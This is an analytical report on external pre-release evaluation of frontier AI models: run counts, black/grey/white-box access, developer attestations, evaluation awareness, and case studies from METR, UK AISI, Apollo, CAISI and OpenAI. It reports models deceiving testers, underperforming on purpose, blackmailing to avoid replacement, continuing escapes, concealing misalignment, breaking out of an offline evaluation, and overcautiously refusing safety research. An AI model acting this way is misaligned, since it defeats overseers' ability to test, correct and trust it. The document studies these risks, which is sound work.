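An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing a misbehavior that occurs with probability p in each run needs enough runs, n, to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is almost exactly 3/p when p is small. If the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, the evaluator needs about 30,000 runs.

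How long this takes depends on the number of runs per day. The table assumes 2,400 a day, which is generous, since Anthropic used about 2,400 in total for its own automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's main test has about 1,000.

| Rate of misbehaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Days needed | Chance of seeing it in three days | Chance of seeing it in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
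| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.25 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 | 51% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 125 | 7% | 40% |

Three days are plenty for seeing behaviour that occurs at least once in 1,000 runs. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator has about a 50% chance of seeing it in that time. At 1,000 runs a day, that chance falls to 26%, and reaching 95% takes a month. Rates this low still matter for a popular model. If customers gave it a million comparable tasks a day, it would misbehave about 100 times daily.

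The same formula also limits what a clean result can prove. An evaluator who sees nothing in n runs can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Three clean days, or 7,200 runs, would put that upper bound at about 1 in 2,400, which is useful but still well above zero.

With enough computing power and generous API limits, an evaluator could finish 30,000 runs in a day by doing them in parallel, so developers could make short windows more valuable just by raising those limits. But someone would still have to find the one bad transcript. METR's automated monitor for deliberate underperformance caught 79% of the artificial examples METR had prepared. At that detection rate, the evaluator would need about 38,000 runs. The monitor also flagged 7 of 51 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR found that all seven were false alarms. If that rate held, 38,000 runs would produce about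 5,200 false alarms, and reading them at ten minutes each would take nearly 900 hours. Fifty-one transcripts is a small sample, and a monitor with a higher threshold for flagging would raise fewer alarms, though it would also miss more real cases.

Real runs aren't independent either. Anthropic's audit ran about 770 scenarios three times each. If misbehaviour depends mainly on the scenario, the repeats add little, and the audit had closer to 770 useful runs than 2,400. A clean result would then show only that the rate is below about 1 in 260. If the model misbehaves only in situations the evaluator never thought to create, no number of runs will reveal the misbehaviour.

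Evaluators can find more by following up on earlier results than by repeating tests at random. In a further audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran about fifty rounds of twenty automated investigators, with each round building on the results of earlier ones. The model reliably refused direct requests for instructions on making controlled drugs, but the investigators found that it occasionally complied when the same request used molecular formulas or looked like an advanced exam question. With about 1,000 well-aimed runs, evaluators can therefore find things they would miss with many more repeats of the direct request. The rounds must run one after another, so this kind of search needs calendar time as well as computing power.

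### Arguments over longer windows

One argument for keeping windows short is that evaluators can, and often do, build their tests in advance. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tested whether the model would attack systems outside the bounds of a cyber exercise. It used Petri, an existing tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so no real system was at risk. UK AISI also had results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could tell that the new model made such attacks more often.

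SecureBio also used a ready-made test for its early finding on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had supplied a variant with its separate biological filters switched off. When SecureBio asked this variant for help in evading biosecurity screening, it rarely refused, whereas earlier models tested without filters had refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI provided an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A short window was enough because the test already existed and failures to refuse were common.

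Ready-made tests become less useful over time, though. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench, one of Anthropic's main cyber tests, and Anthropic wrote that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in that area. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Reuse may also make tests easier to recognise. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, suggested in response to the news about Apollo that models spot evaluations because the set-ups share familiar language and components. If so, evaluators need to keep building new tests, and they need access to the newest models to check whether those tests work.

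A second difficulty, which Charnock and colleagues point out, is that a developer may change a model so much during a long window that the evaluator tests something quite different from what customers get. This is a good reason not to spend four weeks on a single early checkpoint, but early access is still useful. An evaluator can use the early checkpoint to repair tasks, adjust the scaffold and look for surprises, then repeat the important tests on the final version. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max went roughly this way, though it would have gone better if OpenAI had reported the bug before the last three days.

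Release schedules are the hardest constraint. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on November 18, 2026, as Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. If Google had given outsiders four weeks with each model, about the 20 business days that a European code suggests, the windows could have overlapped, and Google could have kept the same pace while releasing each model later. But an evaluator that covered all four would have had two or three Google models to test at once, on top of those from other developers. METR already warns that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some public models late or skip certain releases. Without more evaluation staff, longer windows might just mean that outsiders test fewer models.

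Long evaluations also burden developers. Charnock and colleagues note that they tie up the employees who oversee them and may delay the release. A four-week delay is expensive for a company that expects to replace the model within a couple of months. A long evaluation is easier to justify for a model that works in a new way or is much more capable than the last one. For a minor update, a short check to confirm that the changes really are minor may be enough. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was essentially a check of this kind. However, someone has to decide in advance which releases are minor, and at present that is usually the developer, which wants to launch the model.

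Time pressure also affects the developer's own tests. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk with that model, but it warned that staff on such tight schedules might accept code changes they don't fully understand, which could let a misaligned model influence the measurement of its own abilities. An outside evaluator with separate tests is a safeguard against this, but a weak one if it has only three days.

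## What evaluators are allowed to see

More time helps only with the tests that an evaluator's access allows. An evaluator that can only send prompts and read answers could work for a month without learning whether a model was unable to do a task or deliberately underperformed. If the developer also shares the model's written reasoning, the evaluator may find out in an afternoon.

Charnock and colleagues treat depth of access to the model, information about the model, and time as separate matters, though each affects the others. An evaluator with one week can't get through a long file of internal test reports, so the file is less useful to them. Deeper access can save time, but extra time can't always make up for shallow access. For example, a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, can be very hard to find from the model's answers alone.

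### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs. This access can go far beyond what customers get. Charnock and colleagues include in it early checkpoints, the model's raw reasoning, the option to turn off safety filters, and "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. If a model completes a dangerous task under these conditions, it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

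Grey-box access adds a partial view inside the model and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on data of the evaluator's own. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, for instance, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. In a test where the model approves or rejects a payment with a single word, it might approve a fraudulent one once in 10,000 times. An evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this. An evaluator with log-probabilities can read the probability from a single run. The advantage is smaller if the model reasons before answering, because the probability then depends on reasoning that differs from run to run. It is smaller still if the misbehaviour consists of many actions and could take many forms.

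Fine-tuning helps evaluators put an upper bound on what a model can do. If a model still fails a task after training on similar ones, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than a few failed prompts would be.

White-box access lets the evaluator see and change everything inside the model, including its activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs). The evaluator can look for internal patterns associated with lying, or alter the activations to bring out behaviour that no prompt has triggered. Researchers have found these techniques useful on models with downloadable weights, but as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed model.

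They combine these kinds of access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions and written reasoning | Basic, such as the system prompt and assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Also detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
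| AL3 | White-box | Also full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

None of the eleven documented windows listed earlier fully met even AL1, because all were shorter than 20 business days. The last row matters most for release decisions, because Charnock and colleagues associate decisions that depend on an outside result with that level of access, which nobody had yet given for a closed model. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. They acknowledge that they worked from public information, so some evaluators may have had better access than the paper reflects.

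### What refusals and hidden reasoning conceal

Suppose a model is given 100 dangerous tasks. It solves 30, tries and fails at 20, and refuses the other 50. Its score is 30%, but its real ability could be from 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the refused tasks it could have done. A helpful-only version would narrow that range. If the evaluator has no such version, it can at least report how many tasks the model refused, as OpenAI recommends, so that readers don't mistake refusals for inability.

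Helpful-only versions also help evaluators interpret a model's behaviour. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), Apollo ran more than 4,600 samples designed to elicit deceptive or covert actions. GPT-5's reasoning model took deceptive actions in about 4% of them, compared with 8% for the earlier o3 and 28% for the helpful-only version. GPT-5's low rate therefore seems to come largely from training that the helpful-only version lacked, which an evaluator with only the standard version could not have known. Rates on such samples don't predict how often the model would act deceptively in ordinary use.

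Written reasoning can show whether a model tried and failed or underperformed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes research that gives some reason to trust this evidence. METR gave models clues to problems that the models could not otherwise solve. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, that reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. A complicated deception should be hard to carry out without leaving similar traces, but a model could manage a simple one without writing anything down.

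The developer's own results help outside evaluators notice when their test set-up is limiting the model's performance. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in its cyber exercises when the surrounding software used compaction, which preserves the important context during a long task. An outside team that didn't use compaction would underestimate the model, and might not realise it unless OpenAI shared this result.

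### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025. It gave OpenAI an interim report on August 1, according to METR's Lucas Sato, and OpenAI launched the model on August 7. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access allowed a more meaningful evaluation than with past models. METR could read the model's reasoning in some tests, and OpenAI answered a new "assurance checklist" of questions about how it built and trained the model.

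METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, sabotage AI development, or survive and spread on its own outside human control. It also thought these conclusions would hold after a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

Part of the evidence was the model's time horizon, which was in line with the long-term trend, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. METR also found at least seven tasks the model never solved, and was confident that these failures were due to limits of the model and not faults in the tasks. METR used an automated monitor to check 789 runs for deliberate underperformance and found no clear evidence of it.

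Staff who read some of the reasoning themselves found that the model sometimes reasoned about being in a test, and even changed its approach to suit the kind of test it inferred. In one run it correctly named METR and the exact task, but in others it guessed the wrong test or organisation.

METR acknowledged that its GPT-5 evaluation included no rigorous countermeasures against deliberate underperformance, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the results. METR thought that doing this consistently without being caught was probably well beyond current models, unless GPT-5 was a much bigger step than it appeared. It relied partly on OpenAI's word to rule out such a step.

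### What OpenAI's attestations could establish

The system card summarises six of OpenAI's assertions. Each of them could be true and still leave a problem undiscovered.

| What OpenAI asserted | What could still be the case |
|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities | Safety training had lowered some scores as a side effect |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Other parts of training had created indirect pressure |
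| The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute | The model had unusual abilities that METR's tasks did not measure |
| It had no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume | Nobody had looked closely |
| It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Nobody had run the test that would have produced such evidence |
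| It knew of no techniques or tools that drastically improved performance | Several modest improvements would together have made a large difference |

The last three assertions describe what OpenAI knew. A developer that had tested very little could honestly make the same assertions, so their value depends on the quality of OpenAI's own investigations.

The attestations were still useful because OpenAI's staff could tell METR things it could not learn by prompting the model, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR could also compare some answers, including the claim that capabilities were on trend, with its own measurements. It said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-release evaluations. But a dishonest developer could have given the same answers as an honest one, and METR had no independent way to tell them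 apart.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, it wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true. It had also added questions about OpenAI's internal use of the model. OpenAI replied that it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. An outside test of the model could not have confirmed either answer.

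Brundage and colleagues grade outside assessments on four levels, according to how much they rely on the developer's word. The lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, relies on it most. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Better attestations could not have fixed the timing of METR's access. METR said its main concerns about GPT-5 applied to use inside OpenAI and to theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). By the time METR got access, the best time to deal with a serious risk of this kind would already have passed. A finding could still have affected the public release, but it would have come too late to be much of a warning about internal use. METR therefore wants such assessments to take place before or during training and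 to leave a margin for the next improvement.

### UK AISI's study of four models

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI could see the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, so the study allows a rare comparison between models evaluated with and without that access.

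The team tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the work involved, whether the research would change the model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. In some, the model had to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played the user and made up the results of the tested model's actions. It could also rewind the conversation and try again if the tested model refused or seemed suspicious.

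The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small number of runs, and all the flagged runs that people reviewed were false alarms. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often refused to help, sometimes because of the research's purpose. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format text for the study itself, giving as its reason that the research involved deception or measuring harmful capabilities.

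The models' remarks about being tested differed widely:

| Model | Mentioned possible testing, reasoning off | Mentioned possible testing, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (snapshot) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0%, with its reasoning hidden from UK AISI | 0%, with its reasoning hidden from UK AISI |

GPT-5's figure of zero is the lowest of the models, but it is weak evidence that GPT-5 was unaware of being tested. Souly and colleagues warn that they had less visibility into GPT-5, which also writes little while it uses tools. METR and Apollo could read some of its reasoning that summer, and both found reasoning about whether it was in a test. Their tests differed from UK AISI's, so this doesn't prove that GPT-5 reasoned the same way in the sabotage scenarios. Still, it makes GPT-5's lack of observed sabotage harder to interpret than the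 Anthropic models' results.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a clean result far less informative. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and a test catches 90% of such models when they don't recognise it. If sound models always pass, a clean result lowers that chance from 5% to about 0.5%. If half of the bad models recognised the test and behaved well because of it, the chance would only fall to 2.8%. If nine in ten did so, it would only fall to 4.6%.

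Nobody knows the right proportion. Mentions of testing are a poor guide to it, since a model may recognise a test without saying so, or mention the possibility and then carry on as if the situation were real. UK AISI often saw models do the latter. Apollo found that GPT-5 mentioned evaluations less in the runs where it took covert actions, which suggests that awareness partly restrained it. But it often took them even after considering that it might be in a test. Awareness therefore weakened Apollo's results but did not make them worthless.

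Evaluators can make their tests more realistic. Souly and colleagues took records of UK AISI staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran the same tasks in their simulation. When they asked models to pick out the simulated version, most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. GPT-5 was not part of this comparison. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the work was so sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a model doing equally sensitive work in real use would be suspicious there too. This is a fair point, but it holds only if the real work closely resembles the scenarios, and models may not yet do much work of that kind.

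If the simulated user keeps rewinding the conversation until the tested model stops mentioning tests, the model may be convinced that the conversation is real, or it may still suspect a test and not say so. Souly and colleagues expect this problem to be minor with current models. They also report how often a model mentioned testing across all attempts, so readers don't have to rely on the last one.

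After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, METR said that a better-behaved successor might worry it more. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. OpenAI's monitoring had caught such incidents and OpenAI had shared them with METR, so METR was somewhat reassured that the monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model showed far less of this behaviour, METR would wonder whether it had learned to avoid detection. In one reported incident, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

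Information about training could show whether a model is cheating less or hiding it better. If the developer stopped rewarding cheating, that is a good explanation for a drop in cheating. If the developer punished the model each time a monitor caught it, the model may have learned to hide. METR says a traditional evaluation before release can't settle the matter, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

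### The version tested and the version released

Even a perfect test describes only the version the evaluator had. For GPT-5, that was the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. ChatGPT users got a system that routed each query to either that model or a faster one, and switched to smaller versions after a user reached a usage limit. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests on the "pro" setting, which runs more computation in parallel, because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a strong proxy.

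Whether a mismatch matters depends on whether it makes the test overstate or understate what the released model can do. Customers don't get the helpful-only version either, but testing it usually errs on the side of caution, because it shows what the model could do if its refusals failed. OpenAI's own tests of dangerous capabilities used a more verbose setting than customers could select, which might also have raised scores. Testing an early checkpoint is more likely to understate the released model's capabilities, as happened with GPT-4.

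Differences in behaviour are harder to judge. Further training between the test and the launch might remove a bad tendency, create a new one or make an existing one less visible. The evaluator can repeat its most important tests on the final version, and UK AISI did this in part by accident. When the Opus 4.5 snapshot became unavailable, the team used the released model for one comparison. The two versions had given very similar results on other measures of whether they could recognise a test. This supports the findings about awareness, but is weaker evidence that the two would behave alike in the sabotage scenarios.

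### Why developers limit access

Developers have several reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and white-box access could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. Records from testing a model's safety filters would be useful to criminals if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Evaluators also make mistakes. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models had reached the public internet because Irregular had misconfigured a test environment it intended to isolate.

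OpenAI gives outside evaluators public or production-ready models by default, and offers helpful-only versions or confidential information when a test requires them. This is sensible if evaluators have a real say in what a test requires, because a developer that decides alone can rule out tests that would reflect badly on it.

Other industries already manage similar risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire, logs of everything an evaluator does, and separation of duties. The developer can also let an evaluator run grey-box or white-box tests through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers. For especially sensitive documents, Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few evaluators read them on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. These measures should work fairly well against theft and leaks. They do less to protect know-how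 that evaluators remember, and setting them up takes the developer's staff time. A dedicated liaison and standard terms would save some of that time.

Developers can set up evaluators' access before the last weeks leading up to a launch. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for unsafe use. This took custom work by OpenAI's staff, but the two organisations treated it as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one release. An evaluator with a standing arrangement like this could spend its few days with each new model on testing, because the developer would already have settled the permissions and built the secure access.

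## Whether findings have changed releases

More time and deeper access give evaluators better evidence, but readers of a system card can rarely tell how much that evidence affected the release decision. They have to infer this from what the developer already knew, what it changed after the test, and how much it gave up to make the change.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo to test an early snapshot of the model for deception and sabotage, as a check on blind spots in Anthropic's own assessment. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the model.

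Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the system card. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. In some runs it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write computer worms. It could also underperform on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead to its removal.

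Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause catastrophic harm this way, and expected the attempts would probably have failed in practice. But Apollo wrote that in situations where deception was useful, the snapshot "schemes and deceives at such high rates that we advise against deploying this model". The advice covered use inside Anthropic as well as public release.

Anthropic replied in the card that it had largely seen the same behaviour itself. It attributed most, but not all, of this behaviour to a broader fault in early snapshots, which obeyed harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model before the user's first message). In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. The tests also had artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co."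 For these reasons, Anthropic was unsure how large the risk was in absolute terms, but it accepted that the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 was dramatic.

While investigating the fault, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset, but did not think the omission was the sole cause, so it also made several other changes to training. Its own tests showed a large improvement. In one set of tests, a typical prompt told the model to help a medical advice app sell sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied with such prompts, while the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

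Anthropic then released the repaired version without any results from Apollo's tests on it. It inferred from similar scenarios in its own automated audit that the final model behaved roughly like other models already in use.

Apollo warned against deploying a version of the model, Anthropic did not release that version, and the public got a better one. This could mean that outside testing worked. But Apollo's advice may have changed very little, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and had strong reasons of its own to fix a model that would readily plan a terrorist attack if the system prompt asked for one.

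If Apollo had reported that the snapshot was fine, Anthropic's own testers would still have seen the model obeying harmful prompts, and Anthropic would very probably have made the same repairs. The second reading therefore fits the evidence better, at least for the repairs. Apollo's advice may have made them more urgent, but there is no sign of this in the card.

The earlier release example shows why a confirming result often has so little decision weight. Suppose again that 10% of models are flawed, that releasing a flawed one causes a loss of 100, and that holding any model back this close to launch causes a loss of 40. The developer's own test catches 90% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound models. An outside evaluator then runs an equally good, independent test:

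| Developer's test | Outside test | Chance of a flaw | Best action | Best action without the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 90% | Hold | Hold |
| Alarm | Clean | 10% | Release | Hold |
| Clean | Alarm | 10% | Release | Release |
| Clean | Clean | 0.1% | Release | Release |

The outside result changes the decision in only one row, where the developer finds a problem but the model is released because the outside evaluator does not. With these numbers, an outside evaluator who repeats the developer's work can speed up a release but cannot stop one. To stop one, the evaluator needs a better test than the developer's, or a test for something the developer did not look for. Claude Opus 4 was in the top row because both Anthropic and Apollo had found the problem.

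A test of the final version could have mattered more. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one contributor called it a "strange choice" not to hire Apollo again for the final evaluations, but thought companies that neither admit such risks nor take reasonable precautions were far worse. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger argument for a second test. It argues that an obvious fault can hide subtler ones, and that some of what Apollo saw may have had a different cause, which Anthropic's repairs might not have addressed. It still considers the release very unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

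It is hard to guess what Apollo would have found. Anthropic reported that extreme actions were rare and difficult to elicit in the final model. But it also reported that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario Anthropic had designed so that the model's only other option was to accept being replaced. The model also tended to continue an escape from Anthropic's servers once it believed one was under way. Anthropic added training against this very late, and the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic was not alarmed, because models rarely started such escapes and it trusted its security to stop them.

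If Apollo had tested the final version and repeated its advice, Anthropic would have had to delay the launch or go ahead against its contractor's advice. Either choice would have been good evidence of how much weight such advice carries.

### A rule for biology but not for deception

Outside evidence could more clearly influence another part of the same release, the level of protection. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to evaluate models in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, and the ability to act autonomously. The results determined which "AI Safety Level" of protection a model needed. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released at level 3, with stricter security and extra safeguards aimed mainly at biological misuse.

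Several of Anthropic's outside red-teamers had reported that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for level 3, but it applied the level because it could not rule this out.

The opposite standard of proof applied to the Challenger engineers, who had to prove that the launch was unsafe and couldn't. When a developer must instead rule out danger before relaxing its safeguards, even an inconclusive outside finding can carry weight, because it only has to leave reasonable doubt about safety.

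The red-teamers' reports may still not have been decisive. The model was also better at tasks related to acquiring viruses, so Anthropic might have chosen level 3 even if the red-teamers had been unimpressed. But their evidence was relevant to a question Anthropic had already agreed to answer, and the answer would affect the release.

No such rule applied to Apollo's advice. Deception was not one of the three areas, and Anthropic described its alignment assessment as a first-time pilot. The release process Anthropic described did not require any step in response to an outsider's recommendation against deployment. To its credit, Anthropic still responded to the advice publicly, but it was free to decide what to do about it.

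### Repairs after government testing

The clearest evidence that outside findings change products comes from tests of safeguards and security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two cases from that summer.

The American case concerned ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and browses the web on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand how the system worked, and later found two previously unknown security flaws while testing the released version. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them.

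If CAISI had found nothing, the flaws would have remained until someone else, possibly an attacker, discovered them. The finding therefore changed the product, but it came after the launch and could not have affected that decision.

CAISI also nearly dismissed the flaws, because it thought at first that attackers could not exploit them. Only further analysis showed that they could. A team whose access ended at launch might have reported the two flaws as harmless or missed them altogether. Early access helped here mainly by preparing CAISI for testing that continued after launch.

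UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its staff met OpenAI's roughly once a week and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its rules, and others to further train its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous content. UK AISI then attacked the strengthened safeguards again.

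By the end, UK AISI found it much harder to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many harmful requests. Doing so took sophisticated methods and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have detected a real attacker through its monitoring and banned the account. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger.

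This is better evidence of influence than the Claude Opus 4 case, because the same outsiders tested before and after the repairs. But OpenAI gives no repair times for UK AISI's reports and does not separate repairs made before each launch from later ones. UK AISI also had inside information and an account that OpenAI's systems could not ban. Real attackers would have struggled to find some of the same failures, so the number of reports probably overstates the harm that the repairs prevented. OpenAI had also run three other testing campaigns totalling more than 5,000 hours, which might have found some of the same weaknesses.

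The US and UK governments have both endorsed the results. NIST credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute welcomed the companies' accounts. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the testers had found previously undiscovered vulnerabilities. But both agencies refer readers to the companies' posts for details, and CyberScoop relied on what the companies said. The endorsements make it unlikely that the companies invented the repairs, but add little about how much difference the repairs made.

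The best-documented changes are repairs to safeguards, probably because they cost developers less than delays. A classifier sits outside the model, so a developer can improve it without retraining. In the release example, if a repair costs 1 and removes a flaw that would cause a loss of 100, the developer should make it whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1%. Delaying the launch at a cost of 40 makes sense only when that chance is above 40%. The same finding can therefore easily justify a repair but fall far short of justifying a delay. A one-day fix shows that a developer acts on outsiders' findings when doing so requires little of it.

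SecureBio's early finding on GPT-6.2 Astra fits this pattern. It led OpenAI to update the unfiltered variant, and that update is one of the few repairs that public dates show came before a release. But the fully safeguarded versions never had the problem, so the update strengthened a second line of defence, and the finding gave OpenAI little reason to delay the release.

### A withdrawal on government orders

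In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had already launched. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for some cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the issue narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

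Without that concern, the models would presumably have stayed available. It had far more effect than Apollo's advice had on Claude Opus 4 because it had legal force. Anthropic withdrew the models even though it disagreed with the government about how serious the problem was. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was.

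This order and the earlier cases show that outside findings have led to repairs and a withdrawal. None documents a developer choosing to delay or withhold a launch because of an outside evaluator's findings. That may have happened in private, but no developer's account of these cases describes it.

### What safety frameworks promise

A written rule could give outside findings more weight by specifying their consequences in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

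These consequences depend on how OpenAI classifies the model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision. An outside finding can therefore trigger the rules only if it persuades people inside the company. If METR had concluded in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was Critical, OpenAI's leadership would still have had to decide whether to agree.

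Outside testing contributed to the evidence Anthropic considered for Claude Opus 4. The board and other overseers saw a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

There are good reasons not to give every outside evaluator a veto. A false alarm could hold up a sound model for weeks. An evaluator with a veto might also face pressure, or hesitate to report a weak signal because the consequences would be large. But a framework could require something milder, such as a second test or a written answer from the company's leadership before launch. For Claude Opus 4, such a rule might have led to the missing test of the final version, with fairly little extra work or delay.

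### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has stopped expensive work when its own systems produced a warning. It disclosed three such stops between July and September 2026:

| Disclosed | What prompted the stop | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| July | A model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed | Internal access to that model |
| August | The break-in at Hugging Face, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks |
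| September | A model in training reached the public internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case, in which a limited period of internal use revealed failures that the company's evaluations before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations, improve the model's alignment and add monitoring. It then restored limited access.

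The August pause followed a more serious failure. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an OpenAI model got around the controls meant to keep it offline during an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had no plans to release it.

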